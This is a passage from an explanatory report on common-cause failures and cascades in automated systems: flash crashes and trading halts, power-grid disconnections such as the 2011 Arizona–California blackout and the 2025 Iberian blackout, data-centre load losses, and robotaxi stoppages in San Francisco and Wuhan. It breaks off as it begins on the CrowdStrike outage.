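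Single sellers also moved markets in two of the crashes that Kyle and Obizhaeva compare. Three days after the 1987 crash, futures dropped by 20 per cent at the opening as large sell orders arrived that the press attributed to the investor George Soros. In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale secretly sold billions of euros in futures that a rogue trader had accumulated. A large, hurried sale can therefore disrupt markets even when a person decides to make it.

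The clearest case of similar strategies failing together took place over several days in the second week of August 2007. Many hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares lost heavily, while the main share indices moved comparatively little. To investigate, the economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same type, which bought shares that had recently done badly and sold those that had done well. The simulated strategy lost nearly 7 per cent between Tuesday and Thursday and regained almost 6 per cent on Friday.

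Khandani and Lo proposed that at least one large fund had sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. Other funds held many of the same shares, so the sales lowered the value of their holdings. Those funds then sold too, because their lenders or their own risk limits required it. The cascade spread because the funds' holdings were similar, and it could have happened without an error in any of their models.

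The funds' safety margins had probably become thinner. The simulated strategy's average return fell from 1.38 per cent a day in 1995 to 0.13 per cent in 2007, as more money went into the same opportunities. Khandani and Lo inferred that funds had borrowed more to keep their profits up, so a small fall in prices could use up much more of their capital. Competition thinned the margins in this case, though computers had made the strategy easier to copy. Khandani and Lo did not have the funds' own trading records, so their account is a plausible reconstruction.

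### Flash crashes after 2010

Kirilenko and colleagues write in a summary of their work for the LSE that the 2010 crash seemed like an isolated event until 15 October 2014. Between 9:33 and 9:45 that morning, the price of US government bonds, one of the most heavily traded assets in the world, suddenly rose and fell back without obvious news. The yield on ten-year bonds dropped by about 0.16 percentage points and then recovered.

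American regulators found no single cause. Disappointing retail sales figures an hour before the 12-minute spike had given many traders the same reason to buy bonds, a common cause of the morning's price rise. The spike itself looks more like a cascade, in which buying continued as offers to sell became scarce, but the investigators could not identify what set it off. Automated trading firms did most of the trading during the spike and stayed in the market, but offered smaller amounts. Some bank dealers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices or briefly withdrew.

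The pound fell by about 9 per cent against the dollar just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, and recovered much of the loss within minutes. A committee of central bankers attributed the fall to several factors, including the hour, when few traders were at work and order books were thin. Sales by dealers protecting themselves against losses on currency options probably added to the fall. The crash was mainly a cascade, in a market whose safety margin was thin at that hour.

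On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices dropped sharply. Many holders had bought with borrowed money. Someone who puts up $10 and borrows $90 to buy $100 of Bitcoin loses the whole $10 if the price drops by a tenth. The exchange's software automatically sells the position when the price gets close to that point.

Exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions bought with borrowed money in about a day. The announcement was a common cause that hit all the borrowers at once. The forced sales then cascaded, pushing prices lower and bringing other borrowers to their limits. Borrowing had thinned the safety margin, since a buyer without debt could have waited. Automation removed the hours or days that a human lender might have given a customer to find more money.

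### Trading halts

A halt restores some of the time that automated trading removes. The futures exchange's safeguard in 2010 worked in four steps:

1. The system detected that a chain of stop-loss orders was about to move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, about half a per cent.
2. It suspended trades for five seconds but still let traders enter, change and cancel orders.
3. It held an auction to find a new starting price from the orders that had accumulated.
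4. Normal trading resumed at that price.

Trading paused for five seconds on 6 May, which is too short for most people to assess a crash but long enough for a computer to place thousands of orders. Prices turned immediately afterwards, so the regulators and Kirilenko and colleagues credited the pause with stopping the fall. The timing supports this, although the late trade reports were also labelled at about the same time. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

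A pause on one exchange can also send orders to venues with fewer buyers. According to CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, this happened on 6 May when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture, Procter & Gamble and 3M. Procter & Gamble's shares reached their low of $39.37 at 2:47:15, more than a minute and a half after the futures resumed trading.

Two weeks later the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro (2010), told the Senate's banking committee that regulators and exchanges were preparing limits on how far an individual share could move before trading in it paused. The first version paused trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent or more within five minutes. Regulators later replaced this with price bands that move with the market. If a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes.

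These rules had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after a fall in Chinese markets. Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times that day in 471 shares and funds. Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, whose prices normally stay close to the value of the shares they own because market makers buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other.

When the shares a fund owned had not opened or were halted, market makers couldn't tell what the fund was worth or protect themselves against a loss on it. Many stopped buying, so the fund's price fell and triggered a halt in the fund too. Some funds briefly traded 30 per cent or more below their previous price, although the shares they owned had fallen far less. The halts gave traders more time in each security but disrupted the trading that kept prices consistent between securities.

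The futures exchange's automatic pause contributed to a similar problem during the pound's fall in 2016. Many currency traders used the futures price as a reference, and some withdrew when it stopped updating. A halt is safer if it covers all closely linked markets, or if traders can still find a reliable price elsewhere.

A trading halt can also fail because investors anticipate it. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell before the market reached the limit. The rule closed the market on its first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, less than half an hour after the opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

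## Investigations of automatic disconnections on power grids

A power grid cannot pause the way an exchange can halt trading for five minutes. It stores very little electricity, so supply has to match demand every second. Automatic equipment protects the grid by disconnecting individual lines, power stations or customers. Investigators have found that these disconnections can cause large disturbances even when every device works as its owner intended.

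### Frequency, voltage and ride-through

Mains electricity flows back and forth at a frequency of 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz, in Europe and 60 hertz in North America. The frequency rises if power stations supply more than customers use, because their generators speed up, and falls if they supply less. It is nearly the same across a whole grid, so a device in one town can detect a shortage of power hundreds of kilometres away. According to SMARD, the German grid regulator's electricity data website, a change of more than 0.2 hertz triggers protective disconnections.

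Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives the current, varies across the grid. Engineers control it partly with reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Long lines also supply some reactive power, so the voltage tends to rise when they carry little current.

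A fault is an unwanted path for the current, such as a tree touching a power line. A fault lowers the voltage over a wide area until protective equipment takes the line out of service, usually within a tenth of a second. People at home may notice the lights flicker.

A protection setting usually combines a threshold with a delay. For example, a factory might disconnect if its voltage stays below 80 per cent of normal for half a second. It would then stay connected through a dip to 30 per cent that lasted 50 milliseconds, but with no delay it would disconnect. Disconnecting early protects the factory's equipment but causes a sudden drop in demand on the rest of the grid. The safety margin is the difference between the disturbances that occur in ordinary operation and those that make equipment disconnect.

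Grid operators also keep a shared reserve of power stations that can quickly change their output. They usually size it to cover the loss of one or two very large units, so it may be far too small if thousands of small units disconnect at once.

### Loading lines nearer to their limits

Operators have to run a grid so that it survives the loss of any single line, transformer or power station. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 megawatts. If one fails, its power instantly moves to the other, so the operator can send only 1,000 megawatts over the pair, and each line normally carries 500.

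An automatic protection scheme lets the operator use the half of the lines' capacity that would otherwise be kept spare, sending 2,000 megawatts over the pair. The scheme monitors both lines and, if one fails, disconnects 1,000 megawatts of generation at the sending end before the other overheats. Customers at the receiving end still lose 1,000 megawatts of supply, so the scheme reduces the need for spare capacity on the lines but increases the need for reserves elsewhere.

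Levitt, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Making Full Use of Transmission Capacity*, recommend automatic disconnection schemes as a quick and cheap way to connect new power stations and large customers. They define the schemes by their ability to use a line's full capacity instead of reserving some "headroom" for failures. They consider the schemes good for reliability but warn that they make a grid more complex to operate. Automation allows a thinner margin here because no person could choose and disconnect the right power stations fast enough.

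The blackout of 8 September 2011 in Arizona, southern California and north-western Mexico showed how such schemes can go wrong together. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US transmission grid, investigated it jointly with NERC, the body that writes and enforces reliability standards for North American grids. On a hot afternoon, a 500-kilovolt line that carried power from Arizona towards San Diego went out of service. The grid should have coped, as it had when the same line failed two months earlier. Instead, as FERC and NERC (2012) reconstructed it, the disturbance spread as follows:

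1. The power moved to smaller lines further north and loaded two transformers in the Coachella Valley to 130 per cent of their normal rating. Protective equipment disconnected both in less than 40 seconds, and a third transformer followed.
2. An automatic scheme on a line called the S Line disconnected more than 400 megawatts of generation in Mexico, and then the line itself, to protect another transformer from overload.
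3. San Diego had been relying on that generation, so it drew more power along its remaining route from the north.
4. The load on that route triggered a scheme at the San Onofre nuclear plant, which cut the route. Both reactors shut down, and San Diego and part of Mexico lost all power.

The disturbance lasted 11 minutes and cut off about 2.7 million customers. The organisation responsible for coordinating the western grid issued no instructions during that time, and local operators took only limited action.

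The Coachella Valley transformers had a small safety margin because protective equipment disconnected them at 127 per cent of their normal rating, not far above the 110 per cent at which they could run in an emergency. A NERC standard recommends a setting of at least 150 per cent. Their owner, the Imperial Irrigation District, had chosen a low setting because the transformers were rare and expensive. It also planned to start extra generators only after one transformer had failed. On most days that summer, its staff would have had just enough time to do so before the second failed too, but on 8 September they had no time.

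A computer had predicted the overload 44 minutes before the line failed, but the operator did not see the result. The investigators doubted that seeing it would have made a difference, because the district consistently waited for a failure before acting. Waiting avoids the cost of running extra generators every day, but people then need time to respond, and the protection settings removed that time.

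The automatic disconnection schemes were poorly coordinated. When the S Line scheme operated, the transformer it was meant to protect was carrying only 38 per cent of its normal rating. The transformer's own protection would not have disconnected it below 178 per cent. In a simulation where the scheme disconnected the line but left the Mexican generation running, only the Imperial Irrigation District lost power. The company that owned the San Onofre scheme had classified it as a "Safety Net" and never studied its effect on the wider grid. In another simulation, where that scheme did not operate, San Diego kept its power.

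Before the failure, the two main routes into the area carried 78 and 59 per cent of their permitted maximum, so operators had not used the automatic schemes to fill the lines to their official limits. But the limits were wrong, partly because the studies behind them had left out these schemes. The apparent spare capacity was therefore not real, and the loss of a single line was enough to start a cascade.

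The San Onofre scheme could also have caused a blackout if it had operated accidentally on an ordinary day. The investigators calculated that this could happen when demand in San Diego exceeded 3,500 megawatts, as it had for 851 hours in 2010. A later standard, NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2023), requires planners to check at least every five years that each scheme still serves its purpose and does not interfere with others.

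### Solar inverters with the same setting

Solar panels produce direct current, so each installation needs an inverter to convert it to the grid's alternating current. The inverter's software also determines when the installation disconnects. Until 2011, German rules required solar installations to disconnect when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This was sensible for a single rooftop, because a high frequency means that the grid has too much power. As solar power grew, however, it became dangerous for so many installations to disconnect at the same frequency.

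The German economics ministry (BMWi)'s web page *Grid-related ancillary services* describes a study by the consultancy Ecofys. The study found that about 9 gigawatts of solar power could switch off at once on a sunny day, while the reserve for the whole continental European grid could replace only 3 gigawatts. If a surplus of 3 gigawatts had pushed the frequency up to 50.2 hertz, losing 9 gigawatts would have left a shortage of 6 gigawatts. The frequency would then have plunged, possibly causing a blackout.

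Germany discovered the 50.2 Hz problem before it caused any trouble. *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by the grid engineers' forum FNN, proposed two kinds of correction. Inverters that could follow a curve would reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. With a reduction of 40 per cent per hertz, for example, 9 gigawatts of solar power would fall by only 0.36 gigawatts at 50.3 hertz. Other inverters would still switch off completely, but at frequencies deliberately varied by inverter type, much as Ethernet devices vary their waiting times at random.

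The correction was slow because technicians had to visit most of the sites. FNN counted about 315,000 installations and expected the work to cost €65–175 million, or roughly €200–550 each. Small rooftop systems of up to 10 kilowatts were exempt. By August 2014, work on some 90,000 medium-sized installations had missed its May deadline. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) attributes the delay to the number of network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers involved.

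Meanwhile, another study had found a similar problem at low frequencies. Wind, biomass and other plants with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts would disconnect if the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, when the grid would already be short of power. The government ordered changes at about 21,000 more sites. Since 2018, solar inverters throughout Europe have had to reduce their output gradually at high frequencies, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability*.

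In California, a shared setting caused a loss of power. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire burned beneath important transmission lines and caused 15 faults. Protective equipment cleared them all normally, but after one at 11:45 a.m., solar plants across the region cut their output by 1,178 megawatts. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 megawatts of this to inverters that measured the grid's frequency incorrectly.

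The fault had briefly distorted the voltage waveform that the inverters used to calculate the frequency. They registered 57 hertz or less, although the true frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. Their settings made them disconnect within 10 milliseconds, which is less than one cycle of the current and about a quarter of the time protective equipment took to clear the fault.

Many manufacturers had chosen this setting because a table in a NERC standard listed an "instantaneous" trip at 57 hertz. They thought this required inverters to disconnect, but the standard only allowed it. As a result, competing products had the same fault even though they did not share software.

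About 450 megawatts more was lost when inverters stopped supplying current while the voltage was below 90 per cent of normal. These inverters stayed connected but took about two minutes to return to full output. The remaining inverters, which had supplied about 100 megawatts, switched off because of excess current, for reasons their makers had not yet established.

The manufacturers' remedy for the false readings was to lengthen the delay before an inverter disconnected, so that the distortion would pass first. NERC also recommended that inverters that pause during a voltage dip begin restoring their output within five seconds. It then sent plant owners an alert about their settings, according to ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW of Solar*.

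The Blue Cut event was a common-cause failure that did not cascade. The frequency recovered in about seven minutes. Once engineers knew what to look for, they counted 11 losses of this kind between August 2016 and May 2017. Similar losses continued long after the correction. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* lists losses of 1,046, 532 and 698 megawatts between March and May 2024. These involved wind farms and batteries as well as solar plants, so their causes may have been different.

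The safety margins were thin because the German rule dated from a time when solar power was scarce and the American manufacturers had misread a standard. Neither case fits the idea that operators reduce their safety margins to increase output, because a solar plant earns nothing while it is disconnected and its owner would benefit from a longer delay before disconnection.

### Virginia's data centres

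Northern Virginia has a dense cluster of data centres, which react to voltage dips much as solar inverters do. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a fault. Many faults disappear by themselves, so the line's controls automatically reconnected it several times. Because the device was still broken, each attempt caused another fault. The voltage in the area dipped six times within 82 seconds, to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal.

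About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. The utility had disconnected none of them. According to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the data centres' own equipment had switched them to backup power in one of three ways:

- Batteries took over during a dip and returned the data centre to the grid as soon as the voltage recovered.
- Flywheels took over at the first dip and started a diesel engine. Staff usually have to reverse this by hand.
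- A counting scheme registered each dip. After a set number, typically three within a minute, it moved the data centre to backup power until staff reconnected it.

The counting schemes caused most of the loss. The first three dips came within 16 seconds, and about 1,260 megawatts disconnected from the grid at the third and stayed off for hours. The repeated reconnections and the counting schemes were each reasonable, but together they turned one broken device into a loss as large as the output of a big power station. In Power Magazine, the data-centre engineer Shalin Savalia describes the two as protection schemes that nobody had coordinated.

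The grid had no serious difficulty that evening. The frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. The voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that supplied reactive power. According to PJM Inside Lines, a similar event on 17 February 2025 also removed about 1,500 megawatts. The industry therefore had two warnings before the much larger loss of 22 July 2026.

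That loss began with a common cause and continued as a cascade. The preliminary findings of PJM, which runs the regional grid, and the local utility, Dominion, give this sequence:

1. **The fault.** At 7:56 a.m. a mechanical failure caused a fault on a 230-kilovolt line, and protective equipment correctly took the line out of service.
2. **The common cause.** The disturbance reached many data centres at once, and 2,970 megawatts of demand moved to backup power. These data centres would have left even if none of the others had.
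3. **The link.** With so much less power flowing to customers, the voltage rose.
4. **The cascade.** The high voltage made data centres using another 1,099 megawatts leave, although they had stayed connected through the original fault.
5. **The recovery.** PJM reduced generation and used other equipment to lower the voltage. Supply and demand were back within the permitted range in nine minutes, well inside the limit of 30.

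Each megawatt lost in the first group led to the loss of about 0.37 megawatts in the second. At that ratio, the branching model predicts that a cascade will die out, as this one did. But a single event gives only a rough estimate, and the ratio could be higher if the voltage is high before the fault.

Total demand on PJM's grid fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, or nearly 4 per cent. PJM reported large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effect on reliability. The grid absorbed the drop because enough power stations could reduce their output. Savalia points out that power stations already running at their minimum cannot do this, so the same drop could be harder to handle when demand is low.

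A wider tolerance for high voltage could have prevented the second loss, and longer delays or more varied settings could have reduced the first. NERC's account of 2024 suggests more variety than Savalia's point about copied designs implies, with equipment from numerous vendors responding to the dips in many different ways. Data centres that differed could still fail together if a large share of them were sensitive to the same brief disturbance.

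Data centre owners had good reason to choose sensitive settings, since switching to a battery costs almost nothing and losing power to the servers can be very expensive. By disconnecting early, each data centre increases its own safety margin but reduces everyone else's, much as hospital staff do when they hide free beds. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres are "too sensitive" and disconnect too early.

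Automation made this caution possible, since no person could respond to such a short dip. Customers had given the grid slack when most of them did nothing during a dip. Automatic switching removed that slack, although the owners wanted to protect their computers, not to get more output from the grid.

Sudden losses of demand have also occurred outside Virginia. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) reports 25 of them, each of 100 to 400 megawatts, at cryptocurrency mines in Texas and on the eastern grid between late 2023 and early 2025.

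### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025 a cascade of disconnections cut power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), this was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

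Half an hour earlier, power had begun to swing back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French operators calmed these oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. Both measures worked, but they also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. From 12:32 p.m. it rose quickly, and generators began to disconnect:

| Time | What disconnected | Power lost |
|---|---|---|
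| 12:32:57 | Wind and solar plants near Granada, after a transformer disconnected | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces | 928 MW |

These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage and made more plants disconnect. By 12:33:19 the Spanish and Portuguese generators were falling out of step with the rest of Europe. Two seconds later, the main lines to France disconnected, and the whole Iberian system collapsed soon afterwards. Portugal's grid was fully restored after midnight, and Spain's at about 4 a.m.

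In most of Europe, the voltage on lines of this type may not exceed 420 kilovolts, but Spanish rules allowed up to 435. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so the safety margin between a permitted voltage and a permitted disconnection was 5 kilovolts, or about 1 per cent, for some plants and zero for others. Under the usual European limit, it would have been 15 to 20 kilovolts. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass.

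Many generators also did not adjust to bring the voltage down. Absorbing reactive power lowers voltage, but Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units while generating 100 megawatts absorbed only 10 while generating 50. Shortly before the first large disconnection, large renewable plants had reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, which pushed the voltage up when the grid needed a lower voltage. Several large conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and the rules imposed no financial penalty for this.

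Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, which could have helped. About 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at 12:32 p.m. Operators had disconnected some of the reactors a few minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage too low. They switched the reactors by hand and had no time to assess the situation and reconnect them before the cascade began. In the panel's simulations, more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

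Slow human operators do not always give a system a safety margin. In Spain, the harmful disconnections were automatic and took fractions of a second, so human operators delayed only the remedy. The panel recommended automating the switching of the reactors too.

The automatic emergency defences were designed for the usual danger, a fall in frequency, which they counter by disconnecting customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. They worked as designed on 28 April, but could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage.

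After the blackout, some critics blamed the decline of conventional power stations, whose heavy rotating generators resist sudden changes in frequency. The panel's simulations gave this explanation little support, showing that Spain's grid would still have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe's if it had had more of these generators. The safety margin was thin because of the permitted voltage range, weak enforcement, and generators that could not or did not control voltage. Automation had not used up the margin, but it made the collapse too fast for people to interrupt.

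The blackout also shows that varied settings do not always protect a grid. They helped in Germany because each solar installation that switches off at a high frequency reduces the surplus, so the rest can stay connected. In Spain, each plant that disconnected raised the voltage for the others, so the most sensitive plants could start a cascade that also disconnected the more tolerant ones. In such a system, raising the tolerance of the most sensitive plants does more good than varying the settings.

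The panel made 23 recommendations, 13 of them directly linked to the causes of the blackout, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). They include applying the 420-kilovolt limit in Spain and having generators respond to voltage. The recommendations are voluntary, but Spain has already taken several measures.

### Ride-through rules for large customers

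American regulators began to act on data centres before the large loss of July 2026, but there is still no national ride-through rule. On 4 May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert, asking grid companies to collect data centres' protection settings and find out how quickly the centres reconnect. Responses were due by 3 August.

On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to submit by 31 December 2026 the first binding reliability standards for data centres and similar customers. NERC's draft criteria would cover many sites with a connected load of 20 megawatts or more, including far more than the largest technology companies' campuses. These first standards will not set minimum requirements for riding through voltage or frequency disturbances. PJM expects those requirements in 2027, and NERC's plan for further standards is due in March of that year.

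Texas has moved faster, with state regulators approving a ride-through rule for large computing sites on 9 July 2026 that took effect on 1 August. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) explains that the rule covers voltage, frequency and the return to normal consumption, which can cause a new disturbance if it happens too quickly. A draft paper from a NERC working group recommends the Texas rule as the starting point for a North American standard.

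Zahedi and colleagues describe an earlier version of the Texas proposal. A site would have to stay connected whenever the voltage was between 90 and 110 per cent of normal, and for limited periods outside that range. Once the voltage recovered to 90 per cent after a dip, the site would have one second to return to at least 90 per cent of its previous consumption. Sites that had disconnected completely would reconnect at different times. In Virginia, Dominion asks data centres to stay connected through several attempts to restore a line, which would prevent a counting scheme from reacting as it did in 2024.

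Some of these requirements will be expensive for data centres. Savalia writes that owners can meet some of them by changing settings, but others need new software from equipment makers or a redesign that takes years. Some existing sites cannot comply. The Texas proposal applied only to new sites, which would leave sensitive equipment on the grid for a long time. Germany's exemption for small rooftop solar systems had the same effect.

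A ride-through rule can also lead many sites to adopt the same new disconnection setting. The rule specifies the disturbances that equipment has to survive, but owners may set their equipment to disconnect at that limit, as inverter makers did with the 57-hertz entry. The grid would then cope with more disturbances, but one slightly beyond the limit could disconnect every site at once. After the Blue Cut fire, NERC's investigators recommended considering a clarification that equipment outside the limits may disconnect if it needs protection, but does not have to.

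## Incident records of robotaxi fleets and cloud software stopping together

Driverless taxis stop to protect their passengers, much as data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid to protect themselves. Both precautions cause trouble when many happen at once. Large numbers of robotaxis blocked traffic in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026. Suppliers of cloud and security software have had similar failures and have explained them in more detail than either robotaxi company has.

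### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state, that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes it also sends a request to a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level, answers took longer, and some cars stayed at the junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

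Between noon and 11 p.m., the fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of them, the car then drove on by itself. People had to move the car in the rest, which the city puts at up to 64 cases.

Waymo objects that many things other than dark signals can cause such a stop, including congestion, erratic drivers and a stationary vehicle ahead. It also reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its first account of the day, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, or more than four for every logged stop. The objection is fair, but the logged stops still average almost two per car. The count does not show how long the stops lasted beyond the two-minute minimum, and the city cannot check because Waymo treats the detailed data as confidential.

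*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) presents the city's own evidence from emergency and transport records. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times. The calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher who had called to have the car removed was still on hold ten minutes later.

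The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. SFMTA acknowledges that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the power cut, but thinks the records miss many incidents because staff had more urgent work. For example, Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved a car themselves, while the city found at least four.

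Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency department, complained at a hearing in March that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for robotaxis (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

### How a shared pool of helpers runs out

Waymo's cars share a reserve of remote helpers. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why such a reserve can be ample on one day and far too small on another.

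Suppose each of 800 cars needs one minute of help every 30 minutes. On average, about 27 helpers (800 ÷ 30) are busy. If the cars need help independently, the number rarely rises far above that, and a staff of 40 is enough. If a blackout makes each car need a minute of help every 3 minutes, about 267 helpers would be busy.

With only 40 helpers, the pool can answer 40 requests a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets help once every 20 minutes. In that time it drives for 2 minutes, receives help for 1 and waits for 17. About 680 cars are therefore waiting at any moment. Doubling the staff to 80 would still leave 560 waiting.

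The real overload was much milder, since the cars crossed thousands of dark signals, mostly without long stops. But delays can also cause further delays. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith notes that pictures from that evening showed some robotaxis blocking others. A helper may then have to release a particular car before those behind it can move, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately. Smith suggests that poor management of the queue could make delays worse than the shortage of helpers alone would, though he had no inside knowledge of Waymo's system.

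The power cut was therefore a common cause, and the queue for helpers and the blocked streets may have caused further failures in a cascade. The hotline was a second shared reserve, and it ran short for the same reason as the first. City staff had seen a warning sign in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

Automation used up a safety margin here by reducing the number of people available to judge a confusing junction. When every car has a driver, that number grows with the number of cars, but a robotaxi company saves labour by having each helper serve many cars. Human drivers also got stuck in San Francisco that day, and the city asked residents to stay at home, but the drivers did not have to wait for permission to cross a junction.

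Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as an extra precaution early in the service, when it had fewer cars, and they worked during smaller power cuts. As the fleet grew, Waymo unintentionally left itself little spare capacity to answer them. The low crash rate Waymo reports would not have revealed the problem, because a car stopped waiting for an answer does not count as a crash.

Most of Waymo's remedies reduce the number of requests for confirmation. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals surge, which should help them suspend service sooner than the nearly one hour it took before.

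These changes deal with traffic lights, but an earthquake could confuse the cars in other ways or cut the mobile networks that connect them to the helpers. San Francisco wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with fleet size and to test them in exercises with the city. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's current rule-making should address.

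### A hundred stationary cars in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on main roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Nobody was injured, though videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars.

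Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes a passenger whose journey took nearly two hours instead of the usual 20 minutes. He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by, and his repeated calls to customer service went unanswered. Another passenger reached an employee within seconds of pressing the car's SOS button and got out.

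Accounts differ on how many robotaxis stopped in Wuhan. A traffic officer said 100 or more, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Witnesses in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reported dozens, and a later commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), estimated 80 to 100. The share of the fleet that stopped is even less certain. It was about a tenth if Wuhan had more than 1,000 cars, as Caixin Global reported for late 2024, but other reports put Apollo Go's fleet across all its cities only in the hundreds.

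The latest official finding is still the police's preliminary statement of 1 April, which blamed a "system failure". City officials promised to publish the results of a full investigation, but in early September Baidu had still not disclosed the cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). In its second-quarter results, Baidu (2026) praised the service's "outstanding safety record" without mentioning the stoppage. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a news summary of Baidu's November results, covers robotaxis in Shenzhen, Dubai, London and Hong Kong but not Wuhan.

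The unofficial evidence points to a lost connection. An automated message in one car mentioned a "network issue", and Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网科技 states as fact, without giving a source, that a lost connection triggered the cars' safety procedure, which was to stop where they were.

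If this explanation is right, the stoppage was a common-cause failure that did not cascade. The safety margin the cars lacked was the ability to reach the roadside without outside help. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over instead of stopping in a traffic lane. A draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, would require a car's own system to handle the situation safely when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

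The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, that the government stopped issuing new permits in April, so companies could not add cars, start new tests or expand to other cities. Reuters could not immediately verify this. The freeze also applied to Pony AI and WeRide, so Baidu's fault held up rivals whose cars were still operating normally.

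Bloomberg reported in *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (The Star, 2026) that an industry-wide safety review ended in late June and some cities gradually began to issue permits again. Residents saw Baidu's cars, some with safety drivers, on Wuhan's roads from early July. By August passengers could book rides again in a few outer districts, though in one of them some users waited a long time without getting a car.

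### One faulty file: CrowdStrike

At 4:09 a.m. UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a new file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. Computers that loaded the file crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had by then affected 8.5 million computers. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they included many at airlines, banks and hospitals.

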